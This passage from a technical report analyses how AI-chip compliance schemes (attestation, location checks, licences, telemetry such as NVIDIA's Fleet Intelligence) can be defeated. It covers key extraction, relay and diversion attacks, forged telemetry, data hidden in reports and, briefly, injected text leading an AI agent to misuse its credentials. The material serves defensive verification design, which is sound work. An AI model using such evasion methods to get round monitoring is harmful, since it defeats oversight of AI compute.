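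Patches can also fail. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) observes that vendors have issued several patches that were incomplete or completely ineffective, and presents a tool that systematically tests a processor's isolation. AMD discovered the Transient Scheduler Attacks while following up that research, and SKYFALL got around AMD's defences against them 16 months later. Another AMD defence, Safe-RET, is a sequence of instructions that keeps the processor from speculating dangerously when a subtask ends. Two MIT researchers found that an interrupt at the wrong moment could neutralise it. According to The Hacker News (2026), they informed AMD in February, AMD engineers wrote a Linux fix dated 2 June, and AMD published its bulletin in August. Having the latest patches is good evidence that a machine resists known attacks, but this record gives little reason to expect it to resist new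 ones.

### Writing code that leaks less

When chip makers place a leak out of scope, they leave programmers to defend against it. In *Microarchitectural Attacks on the Stack Engine* (2025), AMD repeats its usual advice to write *constant-time* code, which performs the same steps and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. To get entry 7 from a table, for example, it reads every entry and keeps only that one.

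Constant-time code works well for cryptography, where the secrets are small and specialists write the code. It also suits much of a neural network, because multiplying two large matrices takes the same steps whatever numbers they contain. But developers would have to rewrite the parts that make choices based on the data, such as the tokenizer and the routing to specialised sub-networks. It also fails against an attacker who sees the data more directly. It does not prevent repeated ciphertexts, and SKYFALL can read a key from saved registers however carefully the program used it.

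*Masking* splits a secret into random pieces. To mask a key K, a program picks a random number R and works with R and K ⊕ R. Each piece looks random by itself, and the program picks a new R each time, so an observer has to capture both pieces from the same run. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of pieces. With three, some steps in a cipher need about nine times as many operations. This is practical for a meter that signs one report a minute but not for an AI model, because even the simplest form of masking, with two pieces, would at least double the model's matrix multiplications.

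Another approach is to add *noise*, such as random delays or less precise clocks. Noise is a poor defence against an owner, who can average it out over many measurements. Averaging n measurements reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so ten times the noise requires 100 times as many measurements. If an attack needs 900 measurements and the owner can take 10,000 per second, ten times the noise lengthens the attack from about 0.1 seconds to 9 seconds. The extra measurements might deter a tenant who gets only a few chances to measure, but an owner has time to take them. Noise is more useful when combined with a limit on how often the device will use a key.

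### Moving the secrets to a simpler processor

A server processor is hard to defend because it speculates heavily and shares its caches among many programs. A small dedicated processor, such as the guarantee processor in the flexHEG design, can avoid most of these weaknesses by running only the compliance code, one instruction after another, and excluding the owner's software. Ansari notes that flexHEG's designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open root-of-trust designs that outside experts can inspect. Masking and constant-time code are also practical on such a processor, because it handles keys and totals instead of a whole model.

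AMD's experience with the PSP, its dedicated security processor, shows that separation alone is not enough. The PSP protected the attestation key from SKYFALL, but it keeps important tables in main memory and reaches them over routes that the owner's software can influence. Mior, Staleus and *FABRICKED* all exploited that dependence. Intel's TDX has no equivalent co-processor, so Schlüter and Shinde say Staleus does not apply to it. Intel instead signs attestations on the main processor, where Foreshadow once reached the key.

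A guarantee processor could avoid both problems if it had its own memory for its keys, code and running totals, and if the owner's software could not change any of its settings. The keys and totals would take up little space. The processor's measurements are harder to isolate because they have to come from the AI chip. An interlock would keep the owner's driver from interfering, but it must keep up with heavy traffic, and Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip.

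## What an attestation proves once a key has leaked

A guarantee processor would end its work the way every other design does, by signing a report for a verifier who may be in another country. The verifier has the report and the certificates behind it, but not the chip. To conclude that a particular machine loaded approved software, the verifier relies on four premises:

1. The signature is valid.
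2. Only the genuine device holds the key.
3. The device measured its software correctly.
4. The answer comes from the machine in question.

The verifier can check the signature on its own computer, but it has to trust that the other three premises are true. Researchers have made each of those three false.

| Premise | What removes it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid | Breaking the signature scheme | A future quantum computer, perhaps |
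| Only the genuine device holds the key | Extracting the key | Foreshadow, WireTap, TEE.fail |
| The device measured its software correctly | Falsifying the measurement | DDRop, Mior, FABRICKED |
| The answer comes from the machine in question | Relaying another machine's answer | TEE.fail's borrowed GPU report |

Even if all four premises hold, they cover only what the machine loaded. StackWarp and Heckler interfere with a program after it launches, so a claim about what the machine did afterward also needs the premise that nobody altered the program while it ran.

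Key theft does the most damage because the thief can write the whole report, including the measurements. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the TEE.fail team signed a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Once a key may have leaked, a valid report proves only that somebody with access to the key signed it. If the report includes the verifier's random number, it also proves that they signed it after the verifier sent that number.

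### Break once, run everywhere

Security engineers call an attack "break once, run everywhere" if it takes effort the first time and almost none afterwards. An attacker who cuts a wire with a focused ion beam has to repeat the work on every chip, but a stolen key can be reused if the verifier doesn't limit what one key can sign for. Chuang and colleagues write that their leaked key could sign forged attestation data "on any CPU".

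Suppose, purely for illustration, that an owner wants to make false claims about 10,000 chips. Developing the attack costs $1 million in either case. If the owner must also spend $5,000 on each chip, the total is

$1,000,000 + 10,000 × $5,000 = $51,000,000.

With a reusable break, the total cost stays at about $1 million, and the cost per chip is $100 instead of $5,100.

Even $5,100 may not deter an owner whose chips cost $30,000 each, since it adds only 17% to the price. The risk of discovery may be a larger deterrent. If each physical break-in has an independent 0.1% chance of being discovered, an owner who needs only one has a 99.9% chance of escaping notice, while an owner who performs 10,000 has only a 0.005% chance (0.999^10,000).

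### One claim per key

A verifier can make a stolen key much less valuable by keeping a registry that lists the key of every chip the rule covers and accepts only one current claim for each. A stolen key can then support a false claim about only one chip, so an owner who wants to lie about 10,000 chips needs 10,000 registered keys. If each extraction costs $5,000, the total in the example returns to $51 million.

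The protection is only as good as the price of an extraction, which can be low. According to *Physical integrity*, TEE.fail took about 15 minutes per key. At that rate, one set of equipment running day and night would need

10,000 × 15 minutes = 2,500 hours,

or 104 days, plus the time to open each server and install the interposer. Ten sets would need less than 11 days. These figures are for Intel CPUs. For NVIDIA's H100, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it unclear how well the chip secures its private key.

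A registry also works only if every chip has its own key. Group signatures like those Intel used at the time of Foreshadow would defeat it, because the verifier could not tell how many chips were producing them. A master key shared across a fleet, like the one the TEE.fail team took from Secret Network, would also defeat it.

If two machines make conflicting claims with the same key at the same time, the registry shows that a copy exists but not which machine is genuine. Suspending both would be cautious, but it would let a thief get an honest operator's chip suspended by using a copy of its key. The registry would need a rule for settling such cases, probably by inspection.

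The blockchain industry has begun to build something similar. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a signed registry of CPUs and their physical locations, jointly managed by several organisations. Sakurai notes that adding a machine requires a majority vote and costly evidence, such as members witnessing the machine in person. *Physical integrity* reports that only the in-person witnessing is in operation, that it doesn't scale, and that the public registry has no interface for queries yet. Manual checks would be slow for millions of AI chips, but a manufacturer could register each chip's key at the factory.

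### Relay attacks

In a *relay attack*, the attacker passes off another machine's answer as their own, as the TEE.fail team did with a GPU report. The attacker doesn't need the attestation key, because the genuine machine signs the answer.

The most detailed recent work on relays concerns *attested TLS*. TLS is the protocol that secures ordinary web connections, and it begins with a *handshake*, in which the client and server agree on secret keys for the session. In attested TLS, the server runs in a confidential virtual machine and also sends an attestation report, so that the client knows what software the server is running. The report has a free field where the server can put a value that ties the report to that connection.

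*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven candidates for that value when the server sends its report during the handshake. The candidates include random numbers from the client, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, and combinations of these. The researchers modelled each one in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, and all seven failed.

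The attack is easiest to follow when the report contains the client's random number and the server's public key:

1. The attacker obtains the private half of the server's TLS key.
2. The client connects to the attacker's machine, believing it to be the approved server, and sends a random number.
3. The attacker forwards the number to the genuine server, which returns a correct report containing the number and its own public key.
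4. The attacker passes this report to the client and completes the handshake with the stolen private key.

The client now has a valid and fresh report whose public key matches the connection. It starts sending data, which the attacker can read.

The attacker's first step, obtaining the TLS key, is the hard one, and researchers disagree about how hard it is. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in a vulnerability database, states that the attacker must extract the key. Sakurai argues that this takes a physical attack if the software in the virtual machine has no bugs. Sardar and colleagues reply that the key could also be guessable. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors returned insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, though the team does not claim that this exposed any particular product. The disagreement matters to a cloud tenant, but much less to a verifier checking a server's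 owner, because the owner can carry out a physical attack by attaching an interposer to its own server.

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists the products known in January 2026 to be affected: Cocos AI's own platform for confidential AI computing, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The consortium archived its code in July. Another company, Privasys, acknowledged the flaw that month and moved to a different design in September. According to Sardar and colleagues' September analysis, Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable.

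The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with lower scores for other attacks to argue that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because TEE.fail gives an attacker far more power than this flaw does, but has no score because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks.

The proposed fix is *post-handshake attestation*. The client and server first complete the handshake, which leaves them with a secret that only they share. The server then puts a value derived from that secret into its report. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different secrets, so the genuine server's report contains the wrong value for the client's connection. Oina and Miladinovic's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* reports that Cocos AI has also changed its design, and now ties its reports to the session as well as to the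 server's key.

Including a session value in the report restores the link between the report and the connection only while the attestation key is safe. The approved software on a genuine server will not insert a value from another session, but someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report containing any value.

A *diversion attack* is simpler than a relay: the attacker steers a connection to a different genuine machine running the same approved software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes two ways to substitute one endpoint for another. An attacker can copy the secrets with which the approved server receives data or, without copying anything, use any live machine that satisfies the client's policy. A rule that accepts every genuine CPU with the right measurement therefore lets the owner choose which machine answers.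 The verifier needs to specify the individual machine, which a registry of keys makes possible.

### A location check finds the key

The same logic applies to the delay-based checks that would show where an exported chip is. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A signal has to go to the chip and come back, so a reply within a round-trip time of t milliseconds means that the distance d satisfies

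d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t kilometres.

Suppose a chip should be in Rotterdam, and a landmark server about 60 kilometres away in Amsterdam receives its signed reply after 3 milliseconds. The round trip through optical fibre takes at least 0.6 milliseconds, and routing and signing took the rest. The verifier can't tell how the time was divided, so it can conclude only that whatever signed the reply is within 300 kilometres of the server. That rules out another continent but not Brussels or Cologne. Because an owner could install a radio link that is faster than fibre, a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 150 kilometres per millisecond of round trip, which raises the limit to 450 kilometres.

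*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a dishonest host can add delay but can't reduce it below the signal's true travel time. A fast reply therefore shows that the signer is near, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, since network congestion can also delay a reply.

O'Gara and colleagues describe ways to combine several landmarks, including statistical methods that estimate the most likely position. An owner can shift this estimate by delaying some replies more than others. But delays can't shrink the circle around any landmark, so the signer is always somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap. If the owner may be dishonest, a verifier should rely on the overlap and treat the estimate as a hint.

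The timing check limits how far away the device holding the key can be. If the owner moves the chip to Singapore, about 10,500 kilometres from Amsterdam, and forwards each challenge there, the reply takes at least 105 milliseconds and the check fails. But if the owner extracts the key and leaves a copy on a small computer in Rotterdam, that computer can answer within 3 milliseconds while the chip works in Singapore.

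A registry doesn't prevent this, because the Rotterdam computer sends exactly one location claim for each key. One ordinary server could hold the keys of 10,000 smuggled chips and answer location checks for all of them. The remaining obstacle is extracting each key, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls key extraction the main security issue for location checks.

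One response is to identify a chip by a physical property instead of a key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* measures how quickly a GPU's many processing units respond, which gives each chip a characteristic pattern, and combines this pattern with the distance limit. A GPU in Rotterdam would not reproduce the pattern of one in Singapore. The method is meant for rented GPUs that offer no attestation, and its guarantees assume a cooperative host. An uncooperative owner controls the software that reports the measurements and might learn to imitate the pattern.

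The other response is to make the key inseparable from the chip by putting a location processor and the AI chip inside one tamper-responsive casing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and retrofit. A firmware update would be much quicker, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could use one to add secure, automated location checks. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location verification for exported AI chips, could accommodate a firmware update because it calls for techniques that are feasible at the time of enactment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. A firmware check would rely on the keys already in the chips, so it would stop a smuggler who cannot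 extract them but only make evasion harder for one who can.

### Revoking a key

When a manufacturer learns that a key has leaked, it can add the key's certificate to a *revocation list*, and verifiers that consult the list will reject the key's signatures. TEE.fail, for example, ran a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. In November 2025, Intel told verifiers to fetch a list updated after 9 November, 12 days after the attack became public. Intel warned that a sample verification tool supplied with the bot would still accept the forgeries, because it used a saved copy of the old list.

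That was an easy case, since the researchers had announced the theft and anyone could ask the bot for a sample. If a thief uses a key secretly, Intel has no evidence to act on. A stolen key produces signatures as valid as the genuine device's, and the thief can remove an interposer after use. *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question Elod posted on Intel's user forum, also raises the possibility that someone extracted a second-hand CPU's key months or years before the CPU was installed.

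Most key theft has a victim who may notice it and has reason to report it, such as a bank whose key a criminal has copied. When an owner extracts the key from its own chip, the rightful holder is the thief and will not report the theft. The owner can also keep the genuine chip from reporting to the registry, which then never receives two conflicting claims. The verifier must rely on indirect signs, such as an inspection that finds no chip where the signed replies come from.

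A verifier that can't detect theft can still limit how long a stolen key is useful. One way is to require firmware updates, a process that Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* calls TCB recovery. Intel's server platforms also have a factory reset that gives the machine a new identity. Sakurai suggests using it when deploying a machine, to clear platform information that someone might have collected earlier in order to forge reports.

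Inspectors could also reset a server just before they seal it, and register its new identity. If the verifier then rejects the old identity, keys copied before the visit will no longer work. This would not help if the thief had a root key that the manufacturer built permanently into the silicon, as in the Gemini Lake case.

### Certificates that name an owner

Revocation deals with keys that the verifier knows are bad. The alternative is to accept only machines that somebody has vouched for. Ordinary attestation doesn't provide that assurance. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) points out that an attestation contains no information about who operates the machine. *Physical integrity* gives an example. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so someone could run it on a computer in a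 basement and obtain a TDX report that looks just like one from Google's data centres.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out Intel's format for closing this gap. Its endorsements work much like Sakurai's certificates but cover only Intel processors.

An endorsement still has some value after a key has leaked, because Intel's certificate ties each signing key to the CPU it came from, and a key stolen from any other machine will not match the endorsement. The blockchain networks that relied on attestation alone have moved in this direction. According to *Physical integrity*, every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already had further admission controls or added them.

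Intel's format lets someone other than the owner sign an endorsement, so inspectors could use it for the certificates they issue after examining a server. But endorsements last five years unless the issuer chooses a shorter period, and the format has no way to revoke a single one. If the owner sold a machine after a year, the old endorsement could remain valid for four more unless someone reset the machine. Sakurai's design does include a revocation list for individual machines, and checking it took less than a millisecond in tests.

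Neither scheme stops an owner from extracting the key of an endorsed machine, but both narrow where inspectors have to look, because the only keys worth stealing are then in machines that inspectors know about and can seal.

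## Splitting a device between hardware, cloud software and user credentials

Registries, revocation lists and endorsements are kept on servers far from the chips they describe, and people log in to manage them. A working compliance device therefore has three parts. Hardware in the data centre measures the chip's work or enforces a limit. A cloud service checks the hardware's reports and issues licences or software updates. Credentials, such as passwords, access tokens and signing cards, let people control the other two. Depending on the design, an attacker may need to compromise all three parts or only one of them.

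### What an attacker gains from each part

Suppose a meter beside an AI chip signs a weekly usage report. A cloud service checks the report and, if the total is within the limit, signs a licence for the next week. An administrator at the regulator can log in to register new chips, change limits and view reports.

The meter's main secret is its signing key, and the chip beside it may also hold the key to a protected model. The service holds the key that signs licences, along with every customer's past reports. The administrator's credential is valuable because of what the account can do.

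| Attacker controls | What the attacker can forge | What the attacker can steal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Usage reports for that chip | Anything the chip decrypts |
| Service | Licences for every chip | Every customer's reports |
| Credentials | Registrations and limits | Any report the account can open |
| Hardware and service | Reports and licences that agree with each other | Models that the service releases to the opened chip |
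| Hardware and credentials | Reports from a chip registered at a false address | Models meant only for approved chips |
| Service and credentials | Licences with a convincing approval record | Every report, through logins that look normal |

In this design, an attacker who controls one part can already do damage, and controlling a second part mostly helps hide it. If someone takes over the service and signs too many licences, the meter still holds the true total, so an inspector can check the service against the meter, unless the attacker also controls the meter and can make the two match.

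### When the risks multiply and when they add up

Let h, c and u be the chances that an attacker compromises the hardware, the cloud service and the user credentials in a given year, and suppose the three are independent. If an attack needs all three parts, its chance of success is

h × c × u.

If any one part is enough, the chance is

1 − (1 − h)(1 − c)(1 − u).

With purely illustrative values of h = 0.10, c = 0.05 and u = 0.20, the results are 0.1% and 31.6%.

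Both figures can apply to the same device. Suppose a treaty partner accepts a monthly compliance certificate only if it has three signatures. The meter signs the usage total, the service signs after comparing the total with the site's electricity use, and an inspector signs after a visit. A forger has to compromise all three, so the risk of forgery is 0.1%. But the detailed usage records pass through the meter, remain in the service's database and appear on the inspector's screen. A competitor can steal them by compromising any one of the three, so the risk of theft is 31.6%. Adding a fourth signatory with a 10% chance of compromise would cut the risk of forgery to 0.01%, but it would raise the risk of theft to 38.4% if that signatory also saw the records.

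The low figure for forgery depends heavily on independence. One vendor's signing key might certify the meters, authorise the service's software and validate the inspectors' login cards. If there is a 2% chance that someone steals that key and so defeats all three parts together, the risk of forgery becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%,

which is 21 times higher. The risk of theft rises only from 31.6% to 33.0%. Better passwords would hardly help against forgery at this point. Halving u would lower the risk from 2.10% to 2.05%, while using separate vendors could remove most of it.

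The figures also assume an outside attacker. An owner can take as long as it likes to open its own hardware, and some of the credentials belong to its own staff. If that makes h and u both 1, h × c × u equals c, or 5%. The device's security against its owner then depends only on the parts that someone else controls.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already operates a system with these three parts. It announced the system in December 2025 as an optional service to help data-centre operators keep their GPUs healthy, and later named it Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. It said this would let them verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. At the time,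 the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

The main component on the customer's side is an *agent*, an open-source program that runs on the customer's server. NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows that the agent gets its GPU readings through NVIDIA's driver and management software, and its other readings from the operating system. The agent cannot change a GPU's settings or stop the GPU.

According to NVIDIA (2026), the agent records each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors, as well as the server's processor, disk and network use. It streams this telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud. The agent also collects attestation evidence signed by the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation service checks this evidence daily or on demand and returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. According to NVIDIA, attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so an operator with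 older H100s gets monitoring without attestation.

The agent collects data about machines, not the models or conversations on them, and customers can check this by reading its code or saving a sample of its output. Anyone in the customer's organisation whose NVIDIA cloud account belongs to the right team can see the data. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which customers can change. NVIDIA's servers must be able to read the data because they compare each machine's errors with its history to recommend repairs. NVIDIA also pools anonymous fault data from all customers to help predict failures.

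This design is reasonable for customers who want accurate readings, but a customer under an export rule may want inaccurate ones. In the published design, the GPU signs only the attestation evidence. The other readings pass through software on a machine that the customer administers, so a dishonest customer could alter the agent or feed it invented numbers without opening the hardware. A passing attestation would still show that the GPU was genuine and had approved firmware, but not how heavily it had been used.

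The location labels are even weaker. Customers assign machines to "compute zones" themselves, and an administrator can type in the zone's name when enrolling a machine, so a label such as "Rotterdam" is the customer's own claim. NVIDIA can also estimate a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, which cites a Reuters report, this is about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address. The estimate might reveal the country, unless the owner has extracted the GPU's key and left a copy of the key where the chip should be.

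Honest operators have good reason to enrol anyway. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia who would gladly install the tool if it helped them get approval for GPUs. It could also catch careless smugglers and show investigators where to look. But a determined owner controls both the host software and the login credentials, and the signed evidence doesn't cover the chip's workload or, by itself, its location. NVIDIA plans to continue inspecting customers' sites. Its chief executive told a Senate committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

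### Two attestation services that answer different questions

A verifier can use Intel Trust Authority, a cloud service, to get evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. Intel checks the CPU's TDX report and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service. NVIDIA returns a signed result, which Intel includes in a token covering both processors. The evidence identifies the hardware, its firmware and its measured software, so Intel and NVIDIA can learn which machines are in use and when. They do not receive the model or its users' conversations.

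The risks that Intel's and NVIDIA's checks will accept false evidence can be multiplied only if either check could catch the same false evidence. Intel's check covers the software in the confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA's covers the GPU and its firmware. In the TEE.fail attack, only the CPU's report was false, so NVIDIA's check passed. If each service had a 5% chance of accepting false evidence, the risk for a false report about the software would therefore be Intel's 5%, rather than the 0.25% chance of both services failing.

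### Licences that work without a connection

Offline licensing sends out much less data. With Petrie's on-chip security blocks, a technician could carry the blocks' random numbers out of the building on a memory stick and return with the signed licences. The requests reveal nothing about the model or its data, but the authority can still estimate how much a chip computes from how often it needs a new licence, because each block's allowance falls as the chip computes.

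Other designs limit a chip's total computation directly. Ansari describes a RAND proposal to use the H100's existing performance counters and add logic that sets a maximum based on the licence. Ramiah and colleagues propose a chip that stops automatically after a preset number of operations.

The blocks in Petrie's main design hold no secret, so the risk is concentrated in the service. Anyone who steals the authority's private key can license any number of smuggled chips without opening one. Ansari notes that the blocks keep the public key in MaskROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. If the private key leaked, the authority therefore could not replace the public key on chips already sold. Designers could build in several public keys, with the matching private keys in different vaults, and a command to retire a key. That command would also need strong protection,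 since an attacker could use it to disable honest owners' chips.

A licence also proves little about what the chip did under it. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licences only when auditors have received evidence that recent work followed the rules. They think modified firmware could require such renewals on existing accelerators, though the chip designers would have to sign the firmware. This would give the authority leverage over an owner who stopped reporting, but it would also bring back the data flows that offline licensing avoids.

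US lawmakers may try a similar approach. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Representative Bill Foster plans a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. A chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. The licensing service would affect every covered data centre, including those that had never broken a rule.

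### Telemetry

Telemetry is the easiest information to steal because the system sends it out by design, and it can reveal more than its owner expects. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power, network traffic, processor utilisation and memory bandwidth. These are close to the readings Fleet Intelligence collects. A regulator could use such readings to find unreported training, and a competitor who stole them could learn when a company started a large run and how many GPUs it used. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators who try to disguise their work, so they may well be more useful to the competitor than to the regulator.

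A compromised agent could also hide other data in its reports. Suppose each report has room for 400 bytes that the receiver cannot check, and the agent sends one report a minute. A 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single report. A 400-gigabyte model would take

4 × 10^11 / (400 × 1,440) ≈ 694,000 days,

or about 1,900 years, from one machine. If 10,000 machines each sent a different portion, it would take 69 days. As with side channels, the key is the easier target.

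*Data minimisation* means collecting and keeping only the data the check requires. A location check can work with very little data. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that delay-based checks do not reveal a chip's exact position or expose the data it processes. A usage check could send one weekly total instead of readings every minute. Keeping records for 30 days instead of a year would limit what a thief could take in a single break-in to a month of history.

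Less detailed reports make false ones harder to detect. To compare a meter's readings with the electricity supply, an inspector needs to know when the work took place, and a weekly total may hide a suspicious gap. A smuggling investigation may need records from a year ago. The operator could keep the detailed log on site and send the verifier only its hash, which would reveal any later change. That helps only if the original log was accurate and the operator doesn't claim to have lost it.

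### Stolen tokens

Much cloud software uses *bearer tokens*, strings of characters that give access to whoever presents them. NVIDIA's *Usage*, a guide to the agent's commands, describes how Fleet Intelligence uses them. An administrator creates an enrolment token, which the agent exchanges for a second token. The agent stores the second token on the server and uses it whenever it sends data. If the administrator types the enrolment token into the command, other programs on the machine may be able to read it, so NVIDIA recommends loading it from a file.

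A thief with the agent's token could probably submit false readings in that machine's name, but would need a key for NVIDIA's command-line client to read about the fleet. NVIDIA designed that client to show a fleet overview and list the fleet's machines. A service should keep permission to submit readings separate from permission to view the fleet, so that a token copied from one server does not expose the whole fleet.

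*Short-lived credentials* reduce the damage from a theft. A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in last month's backup. But the machine needs a way to get the next token, usually a longer-lived credential, and a thief who copies that credential can keep renewing. Short lifetimes also make outages worse, because machines with one-hour tokens lose access within an hour if the server that issues them fails. NVIDIA lets administrators choose how long an enrolment token lasts and revoke it early, but someone has to notice the theft before they can respond by revoking it.

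With a *hardware-bound key*, the secret stays inside a security chip that signs each request, so someone who copies the server's disk cannot use the credential elsewhere. An attacker who controls the running server can still get the chip to sign requests until they lose control of it. Because an attacker with physical access may still extract the key, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying GPUs by their physical characteristics instead. In small-scale tests, this method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs. Hardware binding also needs a procedure for replacing broken devices, and an impostor may find it easier to persuade the help desk to issue a replacement than to attack the chip.

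Companies increasingly give credentials to AI agents as well as people. Malicious text in a document can lead an agent to misuse its legitimate permissions. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, guidance from September 2026, recommends placing an ordinary, predictable program between the model and its credentials. The program allows only listed actions, limits how often they occur and releases a credential only for an approved action. Microsoft acknowledges that an allowed action may still be unsafe, so it recommends independent approval for irreversible actions. Changing a chip's registered location or extending its licence would be a good candidate for that approval.

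### Updates, insiders and multi-party approval

An attacker who controls updates can pursue both aims at once. New firmware could make a meter undercount and also leak its secrets. The meter would produce valid signatures, and the service would accept the new measurement if the attacker had also added it to the list of approved versions. This makes the update-signing key a likely source of the common failure in the arithmetic above. A rogue employee whose job involves using the key might not have to steal it.

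Monitoring software creates similar exposure. The documented commands for the Fleet Intelligence agent mostly run with administrator rights, so a malicious version could do far more than read temperatures. Publishing the source code lets customers inspect it, but they also need to know that the package they install came from that code. Microsoft recommends that each component carry evidence of its *provenance*, a record of where it came from and how it was built. Under this guidance, a verifier must also check evidence from the build system, as it would for any other machine, because an attacker could otherwise alter the program before its developer signs it.

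*Multi-party approval* prevents a single insider, or someone with one stolen key, from authorising an update. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough stakeholders named in advance had approved it. Different types of update could require different approvals. The number of approvals required is a trade-off between security and availability. Suppose there are five approvers, each with a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable when an urgent update arrives.

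| Approvals required | Attacker controls enough approvers | Too few approvers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five approvers to sign looks like a good compromise if they are independent, as the table assumes. If all five use signing devices from one manufacturer, a single flaw may defeat them all. Each may also approve a file without understanding it, expecting the others to have checked it. Reproducible builds would help with this by letting each approver compile the source code and get an identical file, but they would not expose a subtle flaw in the source code.

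In a treaty, approvers are also political actors. If five states vote on updates, three allies could outvote two rivals, while a unanimity rule would let any state block a security patch. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the rules for accepting future updates, so a temporary majority might permanently remove the other approvers. A sensible arrangement would require three approvals for a patch and all five for a change to the approval rules, with an agreed procedure for replacing an approver that disappears.

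Multi-party approval does much less against insiders who only want to read data. A database administrator at the cloud service may be able to copy reports without changing any software. Encrypting reports so that only the regulator can read them would stop the administrator from reading them, but the service could no longer check them in the ordinary way. It could run the check inside a TEE, but it would then rely again on hardware that someone with physical access might attack.

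### Weights decrypted on site

Microsoft's guidance addresses a model provider whose weights run on hardware that the customer owns. An attacker could steal stored files and keys, or take the weights from a running machine that has already decrypted them. Before releasing a model, the provider's verifier checks that both the machine and the components that will run on it are trusted. Both checks are needed because a secure machine can load a malicious component, and a good component can run on a compromised machine. The guidance describes a pattern for customers and developers to implement, not a product, and does not specify what data a site should send to the verifier.

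Because a machine's state can change after this check, Microsoft treats the release as a renewable lease. It ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. For a compliance licence, a lease is a strong control, because an unrenewed chip can stop working. For a secret it is weaker. Ending the lease stops the verifier from releasing the model again, but it cannot retrieve a copy. Someone with access to the decrypted weights of a 400-gigabyte model and a 10-gigabit network connection could copy them in

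(400 × 8) / 10 = 320 seconds,

or a little over five minutes. Even an hourly lease would be too long.

Protecting the decrypted weights therefore requires keeping them inside a TEE the whole time they are in use. Microsoft recommends confidential computing for this and warns that an unprotected path to the accelerator may let a privileged host read the weights. It relies on physical controls for anything measurements cannot detect, but these controls are hard to enforce in a customer's building. A provider with very valuable weights might reasonably release only a smaller model to such sites.

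### When the service is unreachable

Designers must decide what happens when the hardware cannot reach the cloud service. If the system *fails open*, the chip keeps running, so an owner can evade monitoring by disconnecting it. If the system *fails closed*, the chip stops, so a fault or an attack on the service can halt legitimate work.

Fleet Intelligence fails open. Its agent can't control the GPU, so the GPU keeps running if the service is down. It has an offline mode that saves readings as CSV or JSON files, which an owner could edit before passing them on. Intel's combined attestation fails closed, returning no token if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. A long delay may also cause the verifier's random number to expire. If both services were available 99.9% of the time and failed independently, a token would be unavailable for about 0.2% of the year, or 17.5 hours. A verifier could tolerate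 that for a daily check, but an AI company might not accept having to get a token before starting every job.

Licences allow a compromise. Suppose a licence lasts 30 days and the chip renews it every week. The chip can then survive an outage of at least 23 days. But a stolen chip can also keep working for up to 30 days after its last renewal. A diverted cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, could complete

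10,000 × 10^15 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

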